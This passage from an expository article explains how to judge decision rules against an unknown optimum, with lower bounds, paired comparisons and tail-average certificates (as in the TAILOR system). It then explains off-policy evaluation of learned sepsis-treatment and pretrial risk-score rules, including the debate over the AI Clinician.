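Both figures also depend on how much computation the solver uses. The network of Chervov and colleagues estimates how far a position is from the solved cube, and the search keeps the most promising positions at each step. When the search kept about 260,000 positions, one network solved 75.4% of the scrambles optimally, and when it kept 17 million, the same kind of network solved 97.3%. The record of 98.4% came from running 26 networks and taking the shortest solution any of them found. A user with less computing power should therefore test the solver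 with the computing power they have. In *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026) report competitive solution lengths with much smaller searches.

Inventory control is closer to ordinary business. In the "lost-sales" problem, a shop's orders arrive after a delay, and customers who find the shelf empty buy elsewhere. The exact solution must cover every combination of stock on the shelf and orders on the way, which is practical only for short delays. van Jaarsveld (2020), in *Deep controlled learning of dynamic policies*, compared several rules with it on problems with delays of two to four periods. Six of these problems had results for all three of the following rules:

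| Rule | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|
| Best base-stock rule (order enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders up to a fixed level) | 3.7% to 9.9% |
| Neural network trained with A3C, a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm | 3.0% to 6.7% |
| Neural network trained with van Jaarsveld's method | 0.0003% to 0.03% |

The A3C network beat the base-stock rule on five of the six problems. A researcher who compared only those two might have concluded that the network was close to the best possible, when its results could still be improved by several percent. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023), in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, note that machine-learning researchers usually compare rules with one another or with human experts, whereas operations researchers compare them with the optimum. They add that the A3C figure for each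 problem came from the best of 250 training configurations. Their own method had an average gap of less than 0.35% in each of four settings where they could compute or bound the optimum.

Gaps this small require plenty of training data. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepStock* that the type of training Alvo and colleagues used tends to overfit when there are few demand histories to learn from, but less so as the number grows. A shop with two years of sales records should not expect a gap as small as one measured with unlimited simulated demand.

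### Lower bounds on the optimum

Exact solvers for the ordinary Rubik's Cube use precomputed tables that can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and Morozov and colleagues explain that this approach does not currently extend to the 4×4×4 cube. Chervov and colleagues found shorter solutions for that cube than the best of more than 1,000 teams in a 2023 competition, but nobody knows how far those solutions are from optimal. The optimum is also unknown for most practical problems, but it is often possible to prove that no solution can be better than a certain value. A solution is then no further from the optimum than it is from that value.

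Suppose a rule packs a shipment into 104 bins, and the items' total size would fill 98.3 bins. Even a packing without any wasted space needs 99 bins, since nobody can use three tenths of a bin. The rule's result is therefore at most

$$\frac{104}{99} - 1 \approx 5\%$$

above the optimum. It could also be exactly optimal, because the calculation doesn't show whether a packing into 99 bins exists.

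The calculation relaxes the problem by letting the packer cut items into pieces, much as the University of Waterloo team let a tour use fractions of roads. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, use a cheap relaxation for each of several computing problems:

- When identical machines share a set of jobs, the last machine cannot finish before the average load per machine, or before the longest job is done.
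- When requests compete for limited capacity, the relaxed problem allows part of a request. Taking the requests in order of value per unit of capacity then gives a limit on the total value.
- When each point in a network may have at most one chosen link, add up the weight of the heaviest link at every point and halve the sum, because each link has two ends. No valid choice can weigh more.
- When a company must place a fixed number of servers near its clients, the relaxed problem allows fractions of a server. On 92% of the cases the relaxed solution happened to use only whole servers, so it was also the true optimum.

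A bound can be far from the optimum, and then a good rule looks bad. Write $H$ for the rule's cost, $\text{OPT}$ for the optimum and $\text{LB}$ for the lower bound. Then

$$H - \text{LB} = (H - \text{OPT}) + (\text{OPT} - \text{LB}).$$

Only the first term on the right is due to the rule. Suppose 100 items of size 76 must be packed into bins of capacity 150. No two items fit together, so the optimum is 100 bins. Their total size would fill only 50.7 bins, which gives a lower bound of 51. Measured against that bound, an optimal packing appears to be 96% too large. Counting the items bigger than half a bin gives a better bound here, since each needs its own bin. A tester can compute both bounds and use the higher one. Best Fit's average excess of 6% in the tests by Sim and colleagues was also measured against the total-size bound, so some of it may be due to the gap between the bound and the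 optimum.

Proved ratios have the same weakness, because a guarantee can improve without any change to the rule. For two inventory models, Xin proved in 2022 that certain ordering rules cost at most 1.79 times the optimum in the limiting case that the proof covers. *Improved Asymptotic Approximation Guarantees for Continuous-Review Lost-Sales and Dual-Sourcing Inventory Models* (2026) observes that Xin's upper bounds on the rules' costs would already give a smaller ratio if someone proved a higher lower bound on the optimal cost.

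Bounds are especially likely to be loose when the future is uncertain. An obvious relaxation lets the planner see the future. For the shop with the perishable product, a manager who knew tomorrow's demand would order exactly that amount and pay nothing for shortages or leftovers. The lower bound is then zero, although the best order without foresight costs 16 a day. In 2010 Brown, Smith and Sun published a way to tighten such bounds by penalizing the planner for using information about the future.

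When the goal is to minimize something, an upper bound on the optimum does not limit how far a solution is from optimal. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI models wrote programs to solve Rubik's Cube. The best program's solutions averaged 19.72 moves, counting a half turn as one move, and the report describes this as within one move of the optimal bound of 20. But 20 is the number of moves that the hardest positions need. The shortest solution for a thoroughly mixed cube averages a little under 18 moves, so if the test used such cubes, the program's solutions were about two moves too long on average. Chervov and colleagues make a similar comparison for the 4×4×4 cube, where their average of 46.51 moves is below the 48 that the hardest position is thought to need. Neither 20 nor 48 limits the gap between a solution and the shortest one, because that requires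 a proof that a given scramble needs at least a certain number of moves.

### Running two rules on the same cases

Someone choosing between two rules can avoid the problem of a loose bound. If the old rule costs $H$ and the new one $H'$ on the same case, then

$$(H' - \text{LB}) - (H - \text{LB}) = H' - H,$$

and the bound drops out. So does the optimum, if it takes the place of the bound. The difference between the rules does not show how good either of them is, but the user can always measure it, because there is nearly always an existing rule.

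Xie and colleagues compared rules in this way at the Chinese company Alibaba, where a learned rule now orders stock for every product that the company itself sells on its shopping site Tmall. The rule covers more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Nobody can compute the optimum, or even say precisely what an unmet order costs, so the company tracks the share of days that end with a product out of stock and the average time before stock is sold. A rule that lowers both is better whatever the exact costs are. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learned rule kept less stock than the company's carefully tuned earlier rule while providing the same level of service.

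It matters that both rules face the same cases. If $A$ and $B$ are the two rules' results, the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

Both rules use more bins on a heavy day, so the covariance is usually large and positive. Suppose the daily number of bins used by each of two packing rules has a standard deviation of 20, and the two results have a correlation of 0.95. If both rules are tested on the same days, the difference has a standard deviation of 6.3. If the warehouse tries one rule in March and the other in April, the covariance is zero, the standard deviation is 28.3, and the warehouse needs 20 times as many days to estimate the difference equally well. Van Jaarsveld's training method also uses this effect by comparing possible orders on the same simulated sequence of demand, so that a lucky week doesn't make a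 bad order look good.

Pairing makes the average difference more precise, but an average can still hide a disaster. Suppose a new rule costs 2 less than the old one in 19 cases out of 20, and 30 more in the remaining case. The average change is

$$\frac{19 \times (-2) + 30}{20} = -0.4,$$

which is an improvement. The worst 5% of the cases is the single bad one, and there the new rule costs 30 more. A developer who selects rules by their average would adopt this one.

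### Proving a smaller tail gap without the optimum

Karimi and colleagues built a system called TAILOR to prevent such choices. A language model writes candidate replacements for an existing rule, and TAILOR scores each candidate by the tail average of the paired differences. For the 20 cases above, the score would be +30. Lower scores are better, and a negative score means that the new rule is cheaper on average than the old one even over the 5% of cases where it compares worst.

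A negative tail average also proves something about the optimum, although nobody has computed it. On every case, the new rule's gap is the old rule's gap plus the difference between them:

$$H' - \text{OPT} = (H - \text{OPT}) + (H' - H).$$

Now take the 5% of cases on which the new rule's gap is largest. No 5% of cases can have a higher average than the worst 5%. So on these cases, the old rule's gap averages no more than its own tail average, and the difference averages no more than its own tail average. Writing $\text{CVaR}$ for the tail average gives

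$$\text{CVaR}(H' - \text{OPT}) \le \text{CVaR}(H - \text{OPT}) + \text{CVaR}(H' - H).$$

If the last term is negative, the new rule's worst gaps are smaller on average than the old rule's. The new rule is also better on average over all cases, because the average of all the differences cannot exceed the average of the worst 5%.

The argument fails for percentiles, which developers often use instead. For example, the old rule might be 100 above the optimum on four of 100 cases and 10 above on the other 96, so the 95th percentile of its gap is 10. The new rule's gap is 90 larger on four of those 96 cases and 1 smaller on all the others. The 95th percentile of the differences is −1, which looks like an improvement. But the new rule has gaps of 99 or 100 on eight cases, so the 95th percentile of the gap rises from 10 to 99. The tail average of the differences is +71.8, so TAILOR would reject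 the new rule.

A positive tail average does not prove that the worst gaps have grown. Suppose the old rule is 40 above the optimum on one case out of 20 and 5 above on the rest. If the new rule costs 30 more on one of the cases where the gap was 5, and 2 less on every other case, the largest gap falls from 40 to 38, but the tail average of the differences is +30. The test would reject the new rule. Rejecting it may still suit a user whose customers would notice the sudden extra cost more than the old gap.

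### The results for GPU admission

The main example in *Robustness Starts with the Objective* concerns the specialised processors (GPUs) that run language models. Requests for space in a batch arrive one at a time. Each takes up part of the batch's limited capacity and has a value based on the amount of text. The rule must accept or reject each request without knowing how many more will come. The existing rule is first come, first served.

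Karimi and colleagues had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 write replacements under different scores, with five runs for each score. They trained on two days of request records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and tested on five later days. For comparison, they included RAISE, a published method that adds deliberately difficult cases to the training set, and a rule that Zhou, Chakrabarty and Lukose designed by hand in 2008. The percentages in the first and last columns are relative to the average value that first come, first served achieves.

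| Score that the search tried to improve | Average improvement | Streams with a worse result than before | Average change in cost on the worst 5% of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of the new rule | 25.7% | 6.4% | +7.4% |
| Average difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | +9.2% |
| Average difference, with difficult streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | +12.2% |
| RAISE | 35.5% | 7.4% | +8.6% |
| 95th percentile of the new rule's cost | 17.2% | 1.6% | −0.6% |
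| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3% | 0.2% | −4.1% |
| 99th percentile of the difference | 8.7% | under 0.01% | −4.6% |
| Tail average of the difference (TAILOR) | 12.3% | under 0.01% | −6.0% |
| None (hand-designed rule) | 6.2% | 0% | −2.4% |

The rules that did best on average turned down low-value requests to keep space for better ones that might arrive later. This works in a long stream, but in a short stream the better requests never come and part of the batch stays empty. Adding difficult streams to the training set did not help, because gains on long streams still outweighed losses on short ones in the score. The rules that TAILOR produced limit how many requests they turn down early on, as the hand-designed rule does.

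TAILOR's rules were safer in the worst streams, but they improved the average by 12.3%, less than a third of the 39.0% that the most aggressive rules achieved. An operator who cares only about total throughput should prefer the aggressive rules. There was no such trade-off on two other problems. In server placement, TAILOR's rules improved the average by 7.8%, compared with 4.7% for rules that the model wrote to improve the average. A perfect search for the best average would have done at least as well as TAILOR on that measure, so the searches that aimed for it evidently stopped well short of the best rule.

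Small differences in the table mean little. The first two scores always rank candidates in the same order, because the old rule's average cost is the same for every candidate, yet their results differ by four percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was about 20 points for both. TAILOR's average improvement varied by only 0.8 points between runs.

### From a test sample to a certificate

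Before starting a search, TAILOR checks whether any rule could pass the test. No rule can beat the existing one on a case where the existing one is already optimal. If more than 5% of the cases are like this, the worst 5% of differences cannot have a negative average. The check counts the cases in which the existing rule's objective value equals a lower bound, since the rule must be optimal there. One problem failed the check, that of scheduling a set of jobs on identical machines to finish as early as possible. The existing rule, which assigns the longest jobs first, matched the lower bound on 35.5% of the cases. A new rule could still lower the average finish time, and perhaps the worst gaps, but it could not pass the test, so the test is least useful when the existing rule is often optimal.

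After the search, Karimi and colleagues fix the chosen rule and run it and the old one on about 28,000 new cases. A negative tail average in the sample is not enough, because the sample may have missed rare disasters. They therefore calculate an upper limit that the true tail average stays below with 99% confidence:

$$U = \frac{(0.05 - \varepsilon)\,\widehat{T} + \varepsilon M}{0.05}, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2n}}.$$

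Here $n$ is the number of cases, $\widehat{T}$ is the average difference over the worst fraction $0.05 - \varepsilon$ of the sample, and $M$ is the most that the new rule could lose to the old one on a single case. With 28,000 cases, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.009. The formula therefore allows for 0.9% of all cases being worse than any in the sample, with a loss of the full $M$ on each.

That assumption gives $M$ 18% of the weight. With an average saving of 5 on the worst 4.1% of the sample, the new rule passes only if $M$ is below about 22. Ten times as many cases would reduce the weight of $M$ to 6%.

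Karimi and colleagues had to work out $M$ by hand from each program's code and the limits on the possible cases. $M$ is zero if the program is given the whole problem in advance, computes the old rule's solution as well as its own, and returns the better of the two. A program that makes decisions as requests arrive cannot do this, because it can't undo earlier choices.

| Problem | Existing rule | Certified runs |
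|---|---|---|
| GPU admission | First come, first served | 5 of 5 |
| Packing virtual machines onto Azure's computers | Choose the computer that the new machine fills most | 5 of 5 |
| Packing items with two dimensions, all known in advance | Use the first bin with room | 5 of 5 |
| Routing network traffic | Shortest path | 4 of 5 |
| Server placement | Add the most useful location each time | 3 of 5 |
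| Choosing links in a network as they arrive | Accept a link if both ends are free | 2 of 5 |
| Packing items with two dimensions as they arrive | Use the first bin with room | 0 of 5 |

In total, 24 of the 35 runs received a certificate. Karimi and colleagues ran the rules for virtual machines on every case in a fixed set of records covering 15 groups of computers over 96 hours. The five certificates from these runs are therefore exact and need no confidence limit, but they apply only to that set.

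Some failures are due more to the size of $M$ than to the rule. All five server-placement rules had a negative tail average in the sample. Three of them compare their solution with the old rule's and keep the better one, so their $M$ is zero. For the other two, the best available value of $M$ was 134,000, the highest cost that any solution could have. With a value that large, the formula can hide a real improvement. Adding the same comparison to those two would have reduced their $M$ to zero, but it would have meant running the old rule as well.

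The complete failure came in packing items with two dimensions (such as processor time and memory) as they arrive. The preliminary check had shown plenty of room for improvement, since the old rule almost never matched the lower bound. The new rules improved the average, but two of the five fell back on the old rule, and none received a certificate. Using other language models, scores or search methods also failed. It is unknown whether any rule could pass.

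### Small cases and large ones

Alternatively, researchers can tune a rule on cases small enough to solve exactly and then use it on large ones. Karimi and colleagues tried this with a tool that searches small cases for the largest gap between a rule's result and the optimum. They gave that gap to the language model as feedback and tested the resulting rules on larger cases.

Tuning on small cases did not reliably carry over to large ones. In traffic routing, it worked about as well as TAILOR's own score. For links that arrive one at a time, it produced rules with substantial losses in the worst 5% of large cases, whereas TAILOR's score produced savings there. For the packing problem that nobody could certify, rules tuned on small cases did worse than the old rule on 11% of the large cases, compared with 0.08% for TAILOR's rules. The small cases also came with a different score, the single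 largest gap instead of a tail average, so some of the harm may come from the score and not from the size of the cases.

Small cases are more useful for checking the test. Karimi and colleagues solved 28,000 small server-placement problems exactly. The old rule's gap from the optimum averaged 2,173 on its worst 5% of cases. For the five new rules, the tail average of the differences gave lower bounds of 6 to 28 on the reduction in that gap, while the actual reductions were 1,685 to 2,157. The bound held every time but greatly understated the improvement, because the new rules helped least on different cases from those where the old rule was furthest from the optimum.

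### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate, like any statistical bound, applies to one distribution of cases. If the GPUs start to receive many more short streams, the operator has to repeat the test on new cases. $M$ may also change, since it depends on which cases are possible.

The certificate also applies to only one existing rule. If that rule is terrible, a certified replacement may be only slightly better, so even a loose lower bound is worth computing. Two rules certified against the same old rule still need to be compared directly with each other. But if B beats A on this test and C beats B, then C beats A, provided that the distribution and the 5% level stay the same. A company can therefore replace its rule several times without comparing each new rule with the original.

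The certificate covers only the objective used in the calculation. In server placement, this was the distance between clients and servers, and the program's running time was a separate requirement. TAILOR discarded candidates that were too slow on the training cases. On new cases, most of the server-placement rules still exceeded the time limit, including some that greatly reduced the worst distances.

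## Estimating a rule's value from records of past decisions

Off-policy evaluation means using records of past decisions and their outcomes to estimate how a different decision rule would have performed. A hospital, for example, cannot treat the same patient twice to compare two rules, as a warehouse can run two packing rules on the same shipment and count the bins. Trying an unproven rule on patients could also kill some of them. But the hospital usually has thousands of records of what doctors did and what happened next, although these include outcomes only for the treatments that patients received.

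Researchers have studied this problem most in sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The best doses for a given patient are uncertain, so doctors treat similar patients differently, which lets researchers learn something from the records.

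### Weighting the records

Suppose doctors give a drug to a quarter of the patients with certain symptoms, and a new rule would give it to all of them. The patients who received the drug have to stand in for the rest, so each counts four times. In general, a record's weight is the probability of the recorded treatment under the new rule divided by its probability under the doctors' practice. If there are several decisions, the ratios multiply. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write the estimate as

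$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_{n,t} \mid s_{n,t})}{\pi_b(a_{n,t} \mid s_{n,t})}.$$

$N$ is the number of patients and $R_n$ is the outcome for patient $n$. At step $t$ the patient was in condition $s_{n,t}$ and received treatment $a_{n,t}$. The new rule is $\pi_e$ and the doctors' practice is $\pi_b$. The method, importance weighting, gives the right answer on average. For a single decision, where action $a$ has an average outcome of $r(a)$,

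$$\sum_a \pi_b(a)\,\frac{\pi_e(a)}{\pi_b(a)}\,r(a) = \sum_a \pi_e(a)\,r(a).$$

The left side is the average of the weighted records, and the right side is what the new rule would achieve.

Most learned rules recommend exactly one action in each situation. A record's weight then drops to zero as soon as the doctors do anything else, so the estimate uses only patients whose doctors happened to follow the rule from start to finish. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records with ten decisions each, and its doctors agreed with the rule half the time, independently at each decision. The expected number of records that follow the rule throughout is

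$$10{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 10.$$

Each of these records has a weight of 1,024. If ten match and eight of those patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 1,024 × 8 / 10,000, or 82%. But 13 could match by chance, with 11 survivors, and the formula would then give 113%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ gives 11/13, or 85%, and the result always stays between 0% and 100%. This version, called weighted importance sampling, has some bias but varies much less.

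The division doesn't add any information, though. A useful measure of how much there is, which Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, report beside every estimate, is the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}.$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate. Ten records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. Eleven records, one with a weight of 90 and ten with a weight of 1, have an effective sample size of only 1.2, because a single patient determines most of the result. If eight of ten equally weighted patients survived, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from 44% to 97%. By comparison, the hospital's full 10,000 records give the survival rate under its doctors' own decisions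 to within about one percentage point.

The number of matching records falls quickly as treatments get longer or doctors disagree with the rule more often. If the doctors agreed with the rule 90% of the time, about 3,500 of the 10,000 records would match. If they agreed half the time but made 20 decisions per patient, the hospital would need about a million records to expect one match. Researchers often soften the rule, for example by assuming that its recommendation is followed only 99% of the time, so that no record has a weight of exactly zero. With two options per decision, this raises the effective sample size in the example with ten decisions and 50% agreement from about 10 to about 12.

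### Filling the gaps with a model

A model-based estimate uses all the records. The analyst works out how often each treatment moved patients from one condition to another, then simulates the new rule in the resulting model and counts the survivors. The estimate varies little from sample to sample, but its accuracy depends on the model's, which is least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

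Gottesman and colleagues show how far off such an estimate can be. They trained a rule on sepsis records, scoring survival as 100 and death as −100, with a discount for each four-hour step. The doctors' practice, under which 21% of patients died, scored about 30. After discounting, a score of about 50 would mean that nobody died. The model's estimate for the learned rule was about 70, which would mean that nobody died and patients also left intensive care in about half the usual time.

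A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision,

$$\hat V_{DR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\hat r(s_n, \pi_e) + w_n\big(R_n - \hat r(s_n, a_n)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose doctors treat 500 of 1,000 similar patients and the new rule would treat all of them. The model predicts that 90% of treated patients survive, but only 400 of the 500 did, which is 50 fewer than predicted. Each treated patient has a weight of 2, so the correction is −100/1,000, and the estimate falls from 90% to 80%.

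If the model is right, its errors average zero, so even wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the model is wrong, the correction still removes its error as long as the weights are right. The estimate therefore needs only one of the two to be right, but it may be biased if both are wrong. Over a long treatment, the weights still multiply at each step, so the correction may depend on very few patients.

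The choice of estimation method can change how decision rules rank. Gottesman and colleagues compared their learned rule with the doctors' practice, random treatment and no treatment. A weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned rule, although some of the model's optimistic bias carried over into the estimate. With weighted importance sampling, the learned rule's advantage disappeared and no treatment looked best.

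### What the records have to contain

All three methods assume that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are frail, and 60% of frail patients survive compared with 90% of the others. A drug has no effect on survival. Doctors can see who is frail and give the drug to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others. Then 84% of the untreated patients survive and 66% of the treated ones. If frailty is missing from the records, a rule of never giving the drug appears to achieve 84% survival, when the true figure is 75%. If the records include frailty, an untreated frail patient gets a weight of 5 and an untreated patient who isn't frail a weight of 1.25, and the estimate is

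$$\frac{100 \times 5 \times 0.6 + 400 \times 1.25 \times 0.9}{1{,}000} = 75\%.$$

No statistical test can show that the records include every factor that influenced both the decisions and their outcomes. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians what they consider when choosing a treatment and checking that the records contain it. An analyst can also calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain the result, or test whether the rule appears to affect something it cannot affect.

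The analysis may also discard information that the records contain. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and trained a rule that looked only at the current group. They repeated the sorting from different random starting points, and the new rules chose the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement with the first rule was 14%. Picking at random among the 25 possible treatments would give 4%. Unless the choice of treatment hardly matters, these rules cannot all be close to optimal.

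The other main assumption is overlap, which means that doctors must sometimes have chosen each treatment that the new rule would choose for the same kind of patient. An analyst can check this more easily, by looking at the weights. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set of Gottesman and colleagues, an average of only 25 had received treatment that matched the learned rule throughout. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a rule that always picked the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

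Poor overlap also helps explain why a rule that never treats anyone appears to succeed. The sickest patients almost always receive treatment, so the records that match this rule come mainly from people who were never in much danger.

A developer can improve overlap by keeping the rule close to current practice and letting it assign probabilities to several treatments instead of naming one. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) does this with a language model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of treatments and writes its explanation only after choosing. Such a rule is easier to evaluate, but it can't differ much from what doctors already do.

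### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the best-known learned rule for sepsis in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital into four-hour steps. They used 48 variables to sort each step into one of 750 states, and grouped the doses of fluid and vasopressor into 25 combinations. In 80% of the admissions, they counted how often patients moved from one state to another under each combination, leaving out rare transitions, and used these counts to estimate the probabilities in a model. They then solved the model for the rule with the highest expected score, where survival for 90 days counted as 100 and death as −100. The resulting rule, the AI Clinician, is provably optimal only within this model.

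Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions with different groupings, and used the remaining 20% of the admissions to select the one with the highest lower confidence limit. They tested that version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units. Weighted importance sampling gave a score of 56.9 for the doctors' practice and 84.5 for the AI Clinician. A score of 84.5 implies that about 8% of patients or fewer would die, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. They also reported that mortality was lowest when the actual doses were close to the recommended ones. On average, the rule recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave.

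The finding about matching doses is weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already tested this kind of comparison on data from the same Boston hospital. They plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses for a learned rule, a random rule and a rule that never treats. Mortality was lowest at a gap of zero for all three. For the rule that never treats, the gap is the actual dose, and sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The other two plots looked similar because most of the doses those rules recommended were tiny compared with the largest doses.

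Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised the main estimate, pointing out that giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors' practice in most of the 500 versions. They argued that if a rule differs from the doctors on difficult cases, importance weighting counts those patients' deaths against the doctors but hardly at all against the rule. They also objected to the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure falls and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one step, the average can make it look as if the doctor treated normal blood pressure.

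Jeter and colleagues built their own version, with one-hour time steps, from the data of 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, this version recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one patient proved little. They agreed that the score for giving no drugs was misleading because it reflected only the healthiest patients. But they argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They called the system a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment.

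The reply answers the claim that the AI Clinician was simply learning to do nothing, but it doesn't show that enough similar patients received the recommended treatment. Komorowski and colleagues offered as evidence of safety that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the decisions in the training data matched the recommendation. But if doctors make a particular choice 5% of the time, three such choices in a row occur in about one record in 8,000. The researchers' model also reproduced the observed death rate, 22.5%, when it simulated the doctors' own decisions. This supports the model's predictions for ordinary treatment, but gives little support to its predictions for a rule that departs from it.

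The original paper also has a sign that the result is fragile. Komorowski and colleagues kept the rule fixed and estimated the doctors' probabilities from 500 different groupings of the data. The lower confidence limit for the AI Clinician was above the upper limit for the doctors in 66.4% of these groupings, and the advantage was not clear in the rest.

The developers then moved towards clinical use. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a passive evaluation, in which the system did not guide care. Off-duty doctors reviewed batches of patient data, which let the team check the system's safety on current British patients. Veeva's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes the next step as running the system in real time in four London intensive-care units, in preparation for a large randomised trial. The registry data in AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*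 show a planned enrolment of 64, a last update in February 2023 and a status of "unknown".

### Later sepsis rules

Sun and Tang trained rules on 18,377 intensive-care stays, using time steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Whichever time step they used for the evaluation, estimated survival was close to 100% for rules with a small effective sample size and fell as the effective sample size grew. One rule had an estimated survival rate of 96.9%, compared with 94.1% for the doctors, but its effective sample size was about 2. A developer who picks the rule with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one with little evidence behind it. Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size to prevent this, but had to choose it by hand.

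They also found that a second method could give a different result from the first. Among four rules tested on one-hour data, the one trained on four-hour steps scored highest under importance weighting, at 97.6%. A model-based method gave it 94.1%, no better than the doctors.

In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) tested such estimates on simulated patients with diabetes, for whom the true results were known. Rules trained on four-hour steps all did worse than the rule that had generated the data. But model-based evaluation on data grouped into two-hour or four-hour steps predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the rules achieved. The predictions were reasonably accurate on data that kept the original timing. Simulated patients are simpler than real ones, but the experiment shows that an evaluation can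 repeat an error in the data and so fail to detect it.

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a rule to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors did so in 31%. It also tended to start earlier and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. When doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81).

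Yes-or-no decisions about one drug are easier to evaluate than choices among 25 dose combinations, but the overlap between the doctors' decisions and the rule's was still limited. Among the 2,362 patients who were given vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14% first received it in the hour the rule recommended.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain the whole association. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the ratio of risks. Here that is 0.9, and its reciprocal $R$ is about 1.11. The E-value is

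$$R + \sqrt{R(R-1)} \approx 1.46.$$

A missing factor that made agreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely, and death 1.46 times less likely, could account for the result. Ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Close monitoring is a plausible candidate, since an attentive team may start the drug earlier and also prevent other complications. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention this possibility. Their tests with outcomes and rules that should show no association found none, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out every missing factor.

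The result also depended on modelling choices. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had the same weight. When the rule gave slightly less weight to later rewards, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.11). Kalimouttou and colleagues conclude that bedside use requires randomised trials. Earlier trials of vasopressin in sepsis had not shown a significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, but they did not test this rule for timing it.

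### A rule that leaves no overlap

Sometimes the existing rule always gives the same decision in the same circumstances. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studied how to improve a risk score that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, receive when deciding whether to release people before trial. One part of the score flags people at elevated risk of a new violent offence. A current violent offence adds two points, or three if the person is 20 or younger. A pending charge and a previous conviction add one point each, and previous violent convictions add one or two. Everyone with four or more points is flagged, and nobody else is.

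The records therefore contain no unflagged people with four points. Importance weighting would require dividing by a probability of zero. A model could extrapolate from people with three points, but many models fit the records equally well and make different predictions for people with four.

Ben-Michael and colleagues keep all of these models, subject to a stated limit on how outcomes can vary. As with Manski's bounds for patients who never answered a survey, the result is a range of possible values for each new rule. They then choose the rule with the best worst case:

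$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}}\ \big[V(\pi, m) - V(\pi_0)\big].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the existing rule, whose value we can estimate from the records, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models that fit the data and respect the limit. Keeping the existing rule is always an option and gives a difference of zero, so if the true model is in $\mathcal{M}$, the chosen rule cannot be worse than the existing one. With a finite sample, this guarantee holds with a stated probability.

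In an invented example, 5% of people with four points commit a violent offence after being flagged, and 6% of unflagged people with three points do. The analyst assumes that, without a flag, the rate at four points would be at most 4 percentage points higher than at three, so at most 10%. Removing the flag from 100 people with four points would then lead to at most five extra offences. If each flag counts as a loss of 1 and each offence as a loss of 10, removing the flags avoids a loss of 100 and adds at most 50, so the safe rule removes them. If each offence counts as a loss of 30, the added loss could reach 150, so the safe rule keeps them.

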